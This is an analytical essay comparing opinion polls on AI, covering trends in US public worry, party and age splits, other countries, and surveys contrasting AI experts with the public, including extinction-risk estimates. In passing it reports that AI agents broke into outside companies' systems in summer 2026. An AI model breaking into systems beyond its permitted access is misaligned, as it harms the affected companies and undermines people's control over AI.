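The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good, according to the poll's trend table (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. The margin of error on the difference between the two polls is at least 4 points, so a small rise in pessimism is possible, but a large one isn't.

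Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of people saying AI has a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The September sample had 1,277 people. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is almost 4 points, so chance could explain the rise. The August poll already came after the Hugging Face attack, so any real rise since then might have more to do with September's news, when an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger and company leaders called for a slowdown. Among respondents, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls.

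Two polls about the speed of AI development could show either no change in opinion or a fall of 10 points, depending on how "not sure" answers are counted. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and in September AP-NORC found 64%. But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too quickly" was 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's.

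Even one firm's results can differ between similar questions. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9 to 11 May, 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question at the end of the month, the figure was between 59% and 71% in every party group, or roughly 65% overall.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center may eventually have better evidence. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, too early to capture much of the reaction to that month's attack, so a third round would make a useful comparison.

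People's general view of AI was already negative, and the incidents and warnings so far don't seem to have changed it much, though they seem to have given pollsters more to ask about. Fear of extinction may have grown more, but Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier result for its question about survival.

### Longer trends

Some headlines from 2023 resemble those from 2026. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that 61% of the 4,415 adults Reuters and Ipsos questioned online in May 2023 thought AI could threaten civilisation. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports a Quinnipiac poll from the same month in which 54% said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help. Quinnipiac's 54% is not directly comparable with its 2026 figure of 73%, because the 2023 question made people choose between a threat and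 a help, while in 2026 they could be concerned about the threat and still expect AI to be a great help.

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults about the likely effect of "high-level machine intelligence" on humanity. They found that 12% expected it to be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction, and another 22% expected it to be bad on balance. Some Americans therefore already had this fear well before ChatGPT. The 12% can't be compared directly with the 33% in the later Ipsos survey, because Zhang and Dafoe asked people to choose the most likely of several outcomes, while Ipsos asked them to rate one risk.

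Pew's question about concern and excitement comes much closer to showing a real trend. In November 2021, about two people were more concerned than excited for every one who was more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Roser points out that the 2021 version used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures. This may have made AI sound more harmless. But the answer options were the same, and the change is large enough that most of it is probably real.

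In YouGov polls, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

### Party

Worry about AI used to be at least as common on the right as on the left. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In 2026 Democrats are more worried than Republicans on almost every question, but the gap varies greatly.

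| Answer (2026) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June) | 56% | – | 49% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | – | 54% |
| Risks are very serious (Economist/YouGov, September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| High risk of extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | 40% | 34% | 24% |
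| High risk of more inequality (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | 66% | 57% | 36% |

The widest gap in the table, 30 points, is on inequality, which divided the parties long before AI became an issue. Majorities in both parties see a high risk of hacking and of job losses. CBS found that views on AI didn't closely follow party or age. In the Politico poll, 17% of both Trump voters and Democratic voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 26% of Democratic voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk. The Politico results are grouped by 2024 vote, so these figures leave out nonvoters. Nonvoters seem to have been much less sure about a pause, since 22% of the whole sample didn't know, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Democratic voters.

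People may be taking their views on AI from their politicians. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, when Biden was president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, under Trump, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while overall confidence had hardly changed. Progress in AI alone doesn't explain why the parties moved in opposite directions, since the technology was the same for both. Trump opposes slowing AI down and has called the danger a hoax, which could reassure his supporters and worry his opponents.

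Democrats and Republicans are closer on policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### Age, sex and use of AI

Younger Americans are often more negative about AI than older ones. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of people in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 or over. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over thought AI was developing too fast.

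The evidence for this pattern is weaker than for the one by party. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 28% of adults under 45 said AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. That result suggests the opposite, although the polls use different age groups and "about the right pace" isn't the exact opposite of "too fast". The pattern may also be recent, because in Quinnipiac's 2023 poll the youngest adults were the only age group that didn't see AI mainly as a threat.

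Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the change. Gallup (2026) found that the share of young adults who expected AI to increase the number of American jobs over the next decade fell from 14% in 2025 to 5% in 2026. Older groups were already pessimistic. A 25-year-old has forty years of work ahead, so predicted job losses matter more to them than to someone about to retire.

There is less evidence on how views differ by sex. In March, NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters, and the Republican pollster Micah Roberts said worries about jobs were especially relevant to younger voters and women under 50 (The Greek Courier, 2026). His remarks don't separate the effect of sex from that of age. Roberts also said negative views were less common among more educated voters.

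People who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to a survey of Americans' fears by Chapman University in California. Using AI may reassure people, or people who are already relaxed about AI may use it more, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right. Still, 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI.

### Other countries

Russians show the opposite age pattern. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 49% of people aged 18 to 29 called them justified, compared with 68% of those aged 60 or over. The newspaper put the total at "more than 60%", but its figures (18% "definitely" and 41% "rather" justified) add up to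 59%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated.

The Russian and American surveys used different questions, so their results don't show that young Russians are calmer about AI than young Americans. The Russian question asked people to judge a fear that others had expressed, and it named only loss of control. The American questions on which young people were more negative were about AI's effect on society in general and the speed of its development. Young Americans might also be calmer than older Americans about loss of control but more worried about jobs.

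YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry was growing in Britain in September 2026, during a week of prominent warnings about AI. In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), YouGov also asked Britons that month whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question differs from all the American ones. A person who puts the chance at 5% might call it realistic without calling it a high risk, so the British answers can't be compared with the American figures of 33% and 73%.

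International surveys partly solve this problem by asking the same questions in every country. In spring 2025, Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A 47-country study published the same year by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones.

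Even when every country gets the same questionnaire, translators have to find words for "concerned" and "excited" that are equally strong in each language. If the Korean word for "concerned" suggests real distress, fewer people will choose it. People in some countries are also more likely to choose middle answers, which would lower both the concerned and the excited shares there.

Online surveys are hard to compare between countries because their samples differ. Where many people lack a good internet connection, these surveys mostly reach city dwellers with more education and money. Ipsos, which runs a yearly AI survey in about 30 countries, warns that its samples in countries such as India are not typical of the whole population. If education makes people there more favourable to AI, as Roberts found in the US, some of the apparent enthusiasm in poorer countries comes from surveying more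 educated people. Comparing changes within each country is safer, as long as the pollster keeps the same method.

### How high AI ranks among people's worries

Most voters who think AI is likely to end humanity don't consider it a leading political issue. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

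By these figures, about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably wipe out humanity and named it as a top issue. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Those who expected extinction were therefore hardly any more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue.

Saying that people don't care would be too strong, however. Respondents could list only two issues, and a voter who can't pay the rent may choose prices and housing whatever they think about extinction. People may also name issues that they expect politicians to do something about. Still, voters who really expected AI to kill their children would surely mention it more often than this. Many respondents probably meant something looser by "likely", or agreed with the statement without having thought much about it.

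Chapman University asks people to rate a long list of fears, and AI ranks much higher there. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in data from spring 2026, corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, followed by another world war and then AI "harming the political process". AI "hurting the economy" came seventh. Fears about AI had never reached the top ten before. Fear of AI replacing people at work ranked lower, though still in the top 25.

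In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three things most likely to cause human extinction. They most often chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). Someone who thinks AI could end humanity may therefore still expect something else to do so first.

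## Studies that asked experts and the public the same questions

Pollsters and the teams that survey AI researchers mostly ask different questions, so their results can't show how much experts and the public disagree. Several researchers have instead asked both groups the same or nearly the same questions. The experts usually expected much more good from AI than the public did, but the two groups were about equally worried about some specific harms, such as misinformation. Very few of the questions were about extinction.

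### How much good each group expects

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, April 2025) reports on surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October 2024. The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on the study, explains in *What Do You Think About AI?* (Communications of the ACM) that no equivalent list of AI experts exists. Pew therefore looked up authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and asked each to confirm that their work related to AI.

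The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of Pew's experts probably study AI's effects on society and have never built a model. Pew didn't weight their answers because nobody knows the make-up of AI experts as a whole, and it warns that the results represent only the experts who responded.

More of the experts (56%) than of the public (17%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years. On Pew's usual question about AI in daily life, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, while 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited.

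The gap was even wider when Pew asked about people's own lives. Among experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally and 15% thought it would harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit and 43% expected harm. A third of the public weren't sure, but counting only people who chose benefit or harm only narrows the gap in expected benefit from 52 points to 48 (84% of experts and 36% of the public).

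Stanford University's 2026 AI Index uses these same surveys, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026), so the gap in the Index is based on answers from 2024. The reuse also suggests that Pew had published no newer survey of experts by spring 2026. In Pew's June 2026 poll, 52% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, almost the same as in 2024. Experts may have become more hopeful, more worried or both since 2024, because AI models improved a great deal in those two years and AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

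A comparison with the British public found a similar gap. O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey of AI researchers reused several questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. In the two surveys, 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, which summarises a *Nature* article on the researcher survey, reports that 54% of researchers and 13% of the public thought the benefits were greater. Subtracting these figures from the totals that O'Donovan and colleagues give leaves about 33% of researchers and 44% of the public who thought risks and benefits were balanced. The gap between researchers and the public is 41 points in the share who see more benefit and 19 points in the share who see more risk.

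The public's answers are also less consistent than they look. When the statistics office asked how AI could improve people's lives, 36% of the public said they didn't think it could have a positive impact, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. But only 28% of the public said the risks outweighed the benefits. If everyone answered both questions, at least 8% of the public saw no possible benefit from AI but didn't say its risks were greater. Some of them may have been unsure or thought AI would make little difference.

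The researchers worked in 92 countries and the public sample came from one, so O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely. They found no substantial differences on any major issue between the roughly 410 researchers based in the UK and the others. Differences between countries are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 41 points. The surveys were also about a year apart, which matters more because the technology was changing so quickly.

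Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, also found the public more negative about AI than practitioners, but their samples were much weaker. They recruited people in 2025 through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in each other's questionnaires. After removing practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, they had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. They found that 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners thought AI's effect on society was negative at the time, while 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners thought it would be negative in the future.

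Both groups in that survey were very pessimistic about AI. Half of the practitioners expected its future effect to be negative, whereas over half of Pew's experts expected it to be positive. The informal recruitment may explain this, because people with a grievance about AI have more reason to click on a link about it. About 30% of the "public" also worked in technology outside AI, although their answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. Loakman and Lin attribute "a substantial response bias" to Pew's use of a questionnaire panel, but their own method is much more prone to this problem. Their survey therefore adds some support for the direction of the gap between experts and the public, but almost none for estimates of its size.

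### Harms that worry both groups

In Pew's surveys, similar shares of experts and the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and about biased decisions by AI (55% of both groups). The public was much more concerned than the experts about AI reducing connection between people (57% and 37%) and about job losses (56% and 25%).

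The difference between expert and public views on jobs depended on whether the question was about total employment or a particular occupation. 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs over 20 years. But about three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs compared with 33% of the public. These answers are compatible because an expert can expect AI to eliminate most driving jobs but create enough new jobs elsewhere to make up for them.

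The British comparison also found agreement on harms. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers the statistics office's list of ways AI could harm people's lives. The top three for both groups were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Santa Cruz Works reports that 77% of researchers and 68% of the public chose misinformation, while 65% of researchers and 71% of the public chose the use of data without consent. In fourth place, the public put worse customer service and researchers put less social contact.

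A shared list makes agreement more likely, since people can tick harms they would never have thought of themselves. When researchers in the same survey wrote down their greatest worry, only about 9% mentioned misinformation. The comparison therefore shows that both groups recognise the same harms, but not that they are equally concerned about them.

In one comparison, experts were more pessimistic than the public about several of AI's effects. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked American adults and an international group of technology experts similar questions about AI's effects by 2040. On wealth inequality, 70% of the experts and 37% of the public expected more harm than good. The experts were also more negative about privacy (79% and 66%), elections (67% and 51%) and human rights (54% and 41%). The public was more worried about employment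 (55% of the public and 43% of the experts) and about how well schools and colleges would perform. The centre calls its canvassing of experts "non-scientific", so those who replied may have been unusually worried. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every group of experts will be more optimistic than the public.

### People who see both high risk and high benefit

In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard compared the views of 2,352 AI scientists with those of a sample of the public. They tried to distinguish people who expect a lot of both risk and benefit from people who expect little of either, since both groups would say "balanced" if asked whether the risks outweigh the benefits.

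O'Donovan and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method for grouping people by their pattern of answers. Each person rates a series of possible harms and benefits. The method identifies a small number of typical patterns, such as high ratings for everything, and estimates which one each person's answers fit best. The researchers choose how many patterns to keep and name each one. The table shows the results they reported.

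| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risk and high benefit) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common view among scientists is therefore that AI will do a lot of good and a lot of harm. If "sceptical" means high risk with low benefit and "positive" means the reverse, adding up the profiles shows that about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public see high risk, while 62% of scientists and 26% of the public see high benefit. This matches the conclusion of Bao's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, that scientists and the public perceived similar levels of risk but scientists saw more benefit.

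The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern, because the profiles depend on the analysis. *Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and colleagues, used a similar method to sort 2,700 American adults into five groups. One was "tepid", meaning people who saw slightly more benefit than risk. The later comparison has no such group, so people with those views would fall into its other groups.

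The data is probably also older than the article's date suggests. Bao's dissertation, finished in July 2022, has a chapter with almost the same title as the 2025 article. If the article uses the same survey, the scientists answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few of them can have been thinking of chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people.

### How likely and how bad

Most of these surveys didn't separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be. A German study, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), asked about the two separately. The journal *AI & Society* published it in April 2026, and an earlier version had appeared as a preprint, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). Petrova (2026) described the study for the website PsyPost in July 2026, in *Experts and the public have radically different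 visions of an automated future*. She reports that the team collected its data in early 2023, so the data were more than three years old when PsyPost covered the study.

Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios about the next ten years, from "AI independently drives automobiles" to "AI destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for likelihood, risk, benefit and whether the outcome would be positive or negative. The researchers converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100 and printed them with percent signs, but a score of 20% is an average position on the scale, not the share of people who agreed.

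The responses to the scenario "destroys many jobs" show why it helps to ask about likelihood, risk and feelings separately. Experts thought it slightly more likely than the public did (57 versus 46), and both groups rated its risk similarly (46 versus 49). But experts felt neutral on average about it happening (+3), while the public felt clearly negative (−34). For "divides society", the likelihood scores were almost the same (44 versus 42), but experts felt much more negative than the public (−78 versus −40).

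Averaged over all 71 scenarios, experts rated benefit at 15 and the public rated it at −5. Experts rated risk at 19 and the public rated it at 35. As in the other studies, the gap was wider for benefit than for risk, though here only slightly. In their overall judgement of AI, experts gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, while the public gave it about twice as much.

The public sample of 1,100 Germans came from a commercial panel and roughly matched the population in age, sex, region and social status. Brauner and colleagues recruited the 119 experts through their own contacts and published email addresses. They wrote to about 450 people and encouraged them to forward the invitation, so the true response rate is unknown. Eleven of the experts said they had only basic knowledge of AI. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so the questions didn't match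 exactly.

Each of the 119 experts rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one. The averages across all scenarios are therefore much more reliable than the score for any single scenario.

### Agreement and disagreement about regulation

Although the experts Pew surveyed were optimistic about AI, most of them, like most of the public, worried more that the US government would regulate it too little than too much (56% of experts and 58% of the public). Majorities of both groups also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public) or in American companies to develop and use it responsibly (55% and 59%).

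In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions about AI systems that can feel and perceive (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Most respondents thought such systems were unlikely to exist yet, and the two groups gave similar forecasts of when they would arrive. But 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate them immediately, while researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against. The public was divided on an outright ban (31% for, 41% against), which 66% of researchers opposed.

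Pew asked people only which of two mistakes worried them more, so someone who wanted one modest new law could give the same answer as someone who wanted a ban. Dreksler and colleagues asked about specific measures, which showed these differences. They also asked about an unusual subject, machines that can feel, and a researcher who opposed rules for those in 2024 might support rules for chatbots.

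Among people with an opinion, similar shares of researchers and the British public wanted companies to get explicit permission from a work's creator before training models on it. The share was between 45% and 50% for academic researchers, industry researchers and the public. When "don't know" answers are included, it was 47% for academic researchers and 43% for those in industry in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, and 37% in a British poll of the public. In that poll, 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers.

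Loakman and Lin found that 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed training on material without the copyright holder's consent. They asked people how far they agreed with a single statement, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues also let respondents choose a system in which creators can opt out. The main difference between the surveys is probably in their public samples, since only 4% of Loakman and Lin's public favoured training without consent.

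### Where the gap is widest

The next table lists the main results by the size of the gap. It leaves out Brauner and colleagues' scores because they aren't percentages of people.

| Answer | Study | Experts | Public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | Pew Research Center | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | O’Donovan and colleagues | 54% | 13% | 41 |
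| AI will have a positive effect on the US | Pew Research Center | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| AI's present effect on society is negative | Loakman and Lin | 46% | 83% | 37 |
| High benefit (two profiles combined) | Bao, Calice and Brossard | 61.5% | 25.6% | 36 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | Pew Research Center | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| Highly concerned about less human connection | Pew Research Center | 37% | 57% | 20 |
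| Risks outweigh benefits | O’Donovan and colleagues | 9% | 28% | 19 |
| AI could cause harm through misinformation | O’Donovan and colleagues | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI could cause harm through use of data without consent | O’Donovan and colleagues | 65% | 71% | 6 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | Pew Research Center | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| High risk (two profiles combined) | Bao, Calice and Brossard | 50.4% | 46.5% | 4 |
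| Government won't regulate AI enough | Pew Research Center | 56% | 58% | 2 |
| Highly concerned about bias | Pew Research Center | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The five widest gaps between experts and the public are all about AI's benefits or overall effect. The narrowest are about false information, personal data, bias and weak regulation. Job losses are the clearest exception among specific harms, because they worry the public far more than they worry experts.

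This pattern appears in studies that used different samples and questions in different countries, so it is unlikely to come from a single faulty survey. The gaps are narrow for harms that many people have already seen or read about, and most of these surveys didn't ask about loss of control or extinction, so the pattern doesn't show that experts and the public agree about risk in general. Probably few of the experts were AI risk researchers, so the gaps are between the public and people who work on AI of any kind.

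### The few questions about extinction

Pew's overview of its results has no figure for extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed only researchers' open answers, which include existential risk. The profiles in the 2025 article combine several harms, and Loakman and Lin reported views on areas such as healthcare and the reliability of information. Dreksler and colleagues asked a more closely related question, whether AI systems that can feel would be more dangerous to humanity than those that can't. 59% of the public agreed, compared with 46% of researchers, but an AI could be more dangerous without being likely to kill everyone.

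Brauner and colleagues asked experts and the public directly how likely it was that "AI destroys humanity" within ten years. The likelihood score was −76 among experts and −20 among the public, so both groups leaned towards thinking it wouldn't happen, experts much more firmly. For "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", experts scored −24 and the public +18, so the public on average leaned towards expecting it.

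Only about 25 experts rated the first of these scenarios, but the 56-point gap is too wide to be due to chance. Even if answers had been as spread out as the scale allows, the gap's margin of error would be about 28 points.

Careless answers are a more serious worry. Brauner and colleagues also asked people how they would feel if each scenario came true. For the destruction of humanity, the public's average was −43 on a scale where −100 is the most negative answer, and hardly anyone can really feel so mildly about it. Participants received about €1 each, and the typical person took under ten minutes to give 75 ratings and answer some other questions. The researchers had removed people who failed an attention check or answered very fast, but some of those who remained were probably clicking without reading.

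Random clicks average zero, so they pull every score towards the middle and would make the public look less sure that humanity will survive. The public's likelihood score of +69 for self-driving cars limits how much random clicking there can have been. If more than 31% had clicked at random, the others would have needed an average above the maximum of +100. If 31% did click at random and the other 69% agreed exactly with the experts about the destruction of humanity, the public's score would have been 0.69 × −76, or about −52. The actual score was −20, so random clicking can explain at most 24 of the 56 points between the public and the experts. The public does seem to have thought the destruction of humanity more likely than the experts did.

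*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The audience at a Harvard University event answered it beforehand. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The mean was 50.5% for the audience and 16.2% for the researchers.

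People who attend an evening event about existential risk are much more likely than the general public to be worried about it, so this study doesn't compare researchers with the public. The organisers also offered bands instead of asking for a number, added a condition to the wording and asked more than two years later. The study mainly shows that asking two groups the same question isn't enough to compare them if one group is self-selected.

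The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes members of the public as well as experts and forecasters, could provide a better test. Its question about a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's people covers more than extinction, but it does define the outcome. Everyone would also have to answer in the same format, because the "1 in X" format led to much lower estimates in the institute's own experiment.

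The panel also predicts how fast AI will progress, which could help explain any difference between the groups. If members of the public expected slower progress than experts but a higher chance of catastrophe, expecting powerful AI sooner couldn't be the reason for their greater worry. They would have to think that a given level of AI is more dangerous, or mean something different by their numbers.

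## Why the groups differ

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, and AI risk researchers are much more worried about a catastrophe than other AI researchers. These differences might come from where people work, the share of men in each group, how much people know about AI, or whether they expect to gain or lose from it. Employer and sex explain only a small part of the gap between experts and the public. Whether people expect to gain or lose fits the data better, but people may expect to gain because they are already optimistic about AI.

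Almost all the evidence comes from surveys that each person answered once. Such surveys can show, for example, that people at companies are more optimistic, but not why. Most of the figures are about AI's overall effect, and only a few small studies covered catastrophe.

### Employer

Two-thirds of the 1,013 AI experts in Pew Research Center's 2024 survey worked at a college or university, and 21% worked at a private company.

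| Answer | Company experts | University experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US | 63% | 55% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 54% | 45% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 80% | 75% | 24% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | 59% |

Experts as a whole were 39 points more positive than the public about AI's effect on the US. Company experts were more positive than university experts, but counting only university experts narrows the gap by just one point, to 38.

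Pew surveyed about 213 company experts and 669 university experts, so the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is roughly 6 to 8 points. This margin is only a guide, because Pew invited everyone on its list whose email address it could find instead of drawing a random sample. The differences in excitement and in the expected effect on the US are barely larger than the margin, and the difference in personal benefit is smaller than the margin.

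The 21-point difference in trust is far too large to be due to chance. University experts distrusted AI companies as much as the public did. Pew found that the two groups of experts had similar confidence in the government, so company staff don't simply trust institutions more. They may know from the inside that their companies are careful, or they may be defending their own work, and the survey answers would be the same in either case.

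The experts' specialties could also explain part of the difference. Pew's list of conferences included trade events, such as the AI Summit New York, and academic meetings on fairness and ethics. If more of the university experts studied AI's harms and more of the company experts sold AI products, the two groups would differ even if their employers hadn't influenced them. Comparing university and company experts in the same specialty would test this.

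O'Donovan and colleagues also found modest differences by sector, including over hype and whether the public worries too much. But researchers in every sector were about equally likely to say that most people don't understand AI's risks, and that computer scientists are the best people to understand them. When they named their greatest worry, 9% of company researchers and 7% of university researchers mentioned jobs, while 2% of university researchers and almost nobody at companies mentioned the environment. The team did not report a difference by sector in how many named existential risk.

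The result on jobs is weak. O'Donovan and colleagues give no significance test for it, and with at most about 855 answers from outside universities, a difference of 2 points is about as large as its margin of error. They used 51 categories of worry, and at their threshold about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance. The results on hype and the environment passed a much stricter test. The environmental result fits the idea that people overlook harms their employer causes, but company researchers may also work on different topics.

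### Differences among AI risk researchers

Employers seem to matter more among people who study AI risk. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of the nonprofit MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

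That is far above the 5% that AI Impacts found among AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, but the questions aren't equivalent. One of Bensinger's respondents pointed out that his wording could include a future that is far better than the present but not as good as it might have been. The next table groups the answers by the employer respondents named.

| Employer | Respondents | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
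| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 66–98% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 43% | 6–50% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 15–63% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 26% | 2–30% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 15% | 10–56% |
| Not stated | 17 | 35% | 3–95% |

(One person who named no employer gave a range instead of a number, so the last row's median and range leave out that answer.)

All five people from MIRI gave higher answers than any of the 22 people who named another employer. If employer and opinion were unrelated, the chance of these five taking the top five places out of 27 would be about 1 in 81,000. But the median answer was higher at OpenAI than at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the pattern doesn't follow the division between companies and universities.

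These numbers are small, and 17 people didn't name an employer. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that some may have adjusted their answers because they knew he considered the risk high. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer, although he had sent the survey there. The results are also more than five years old.

Bensinger had expected more agreement. In 2017, he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim similar to his survey's question about harm from too little technical safety research. In 2021, 11 of the 19 people he could check (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed, but also that his original claim might have been wrong.

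### Adopting an employer's view or choosing a like-minded one

Someone who joins MIRI will hear its arguments every day and may come to accept them. But MIRI exists because its leaders think AI could be catastrophic, so a researcher who puts the risk at 2% would have little reason to apply. Suppose MIRI hired five people who put the risk at 30%, and they all raised their estimates to 70% because of its arguments. A later survey would find the same result as if MIRI had hired five people who already put the risk at 70%.

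The same problem arises with companies. Their staff may play down the risks to feel better about their work, or people who worry less may be more willing to take jobs there. Staff also leave when they disagree, which makes those who remain look more united.

Limited evidence suggests that people form some opinions before they start working. In the survey of technology founders, which wasn't about AI risk, computer science students already shared many of the founders' views. But the students may be learning those views from the industry they hope to join.

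A better study would question people before their first job and again two years later. It could recruit from training programmes such as MATS, whose fellows go on to many different employers. If future company staff were less worried than the others before they started work, people would be choosing like-minded employers. If the groups began with the same views and later differed, employers would probably be changing people's minds. The study would need to follow people at every type of employer, since an event like the July 2026 hacks could change everybody's opinion at once.

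### More men among the experts

Among Pew's experts, 74% were men and 21% were women; the others gave another answer or none. Men were much more positive, with 63% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US, compared with 36% of women. An expert sample with as many women as men would therefore look less optimistic:

$$0.5 \times 63\% + 0.5 \times 36\% = 49.5\%$$

The actual figure was 56%, which is 39 points above the public's 17%. The calculation reduces that gap to 32.5 points. The table shows the same calculation for other questions.

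| Answer | Experts | Experts if half were women | Public | Original gap (points) | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the US | 56% | 49.5% | 17% | 39 | 32.5 |
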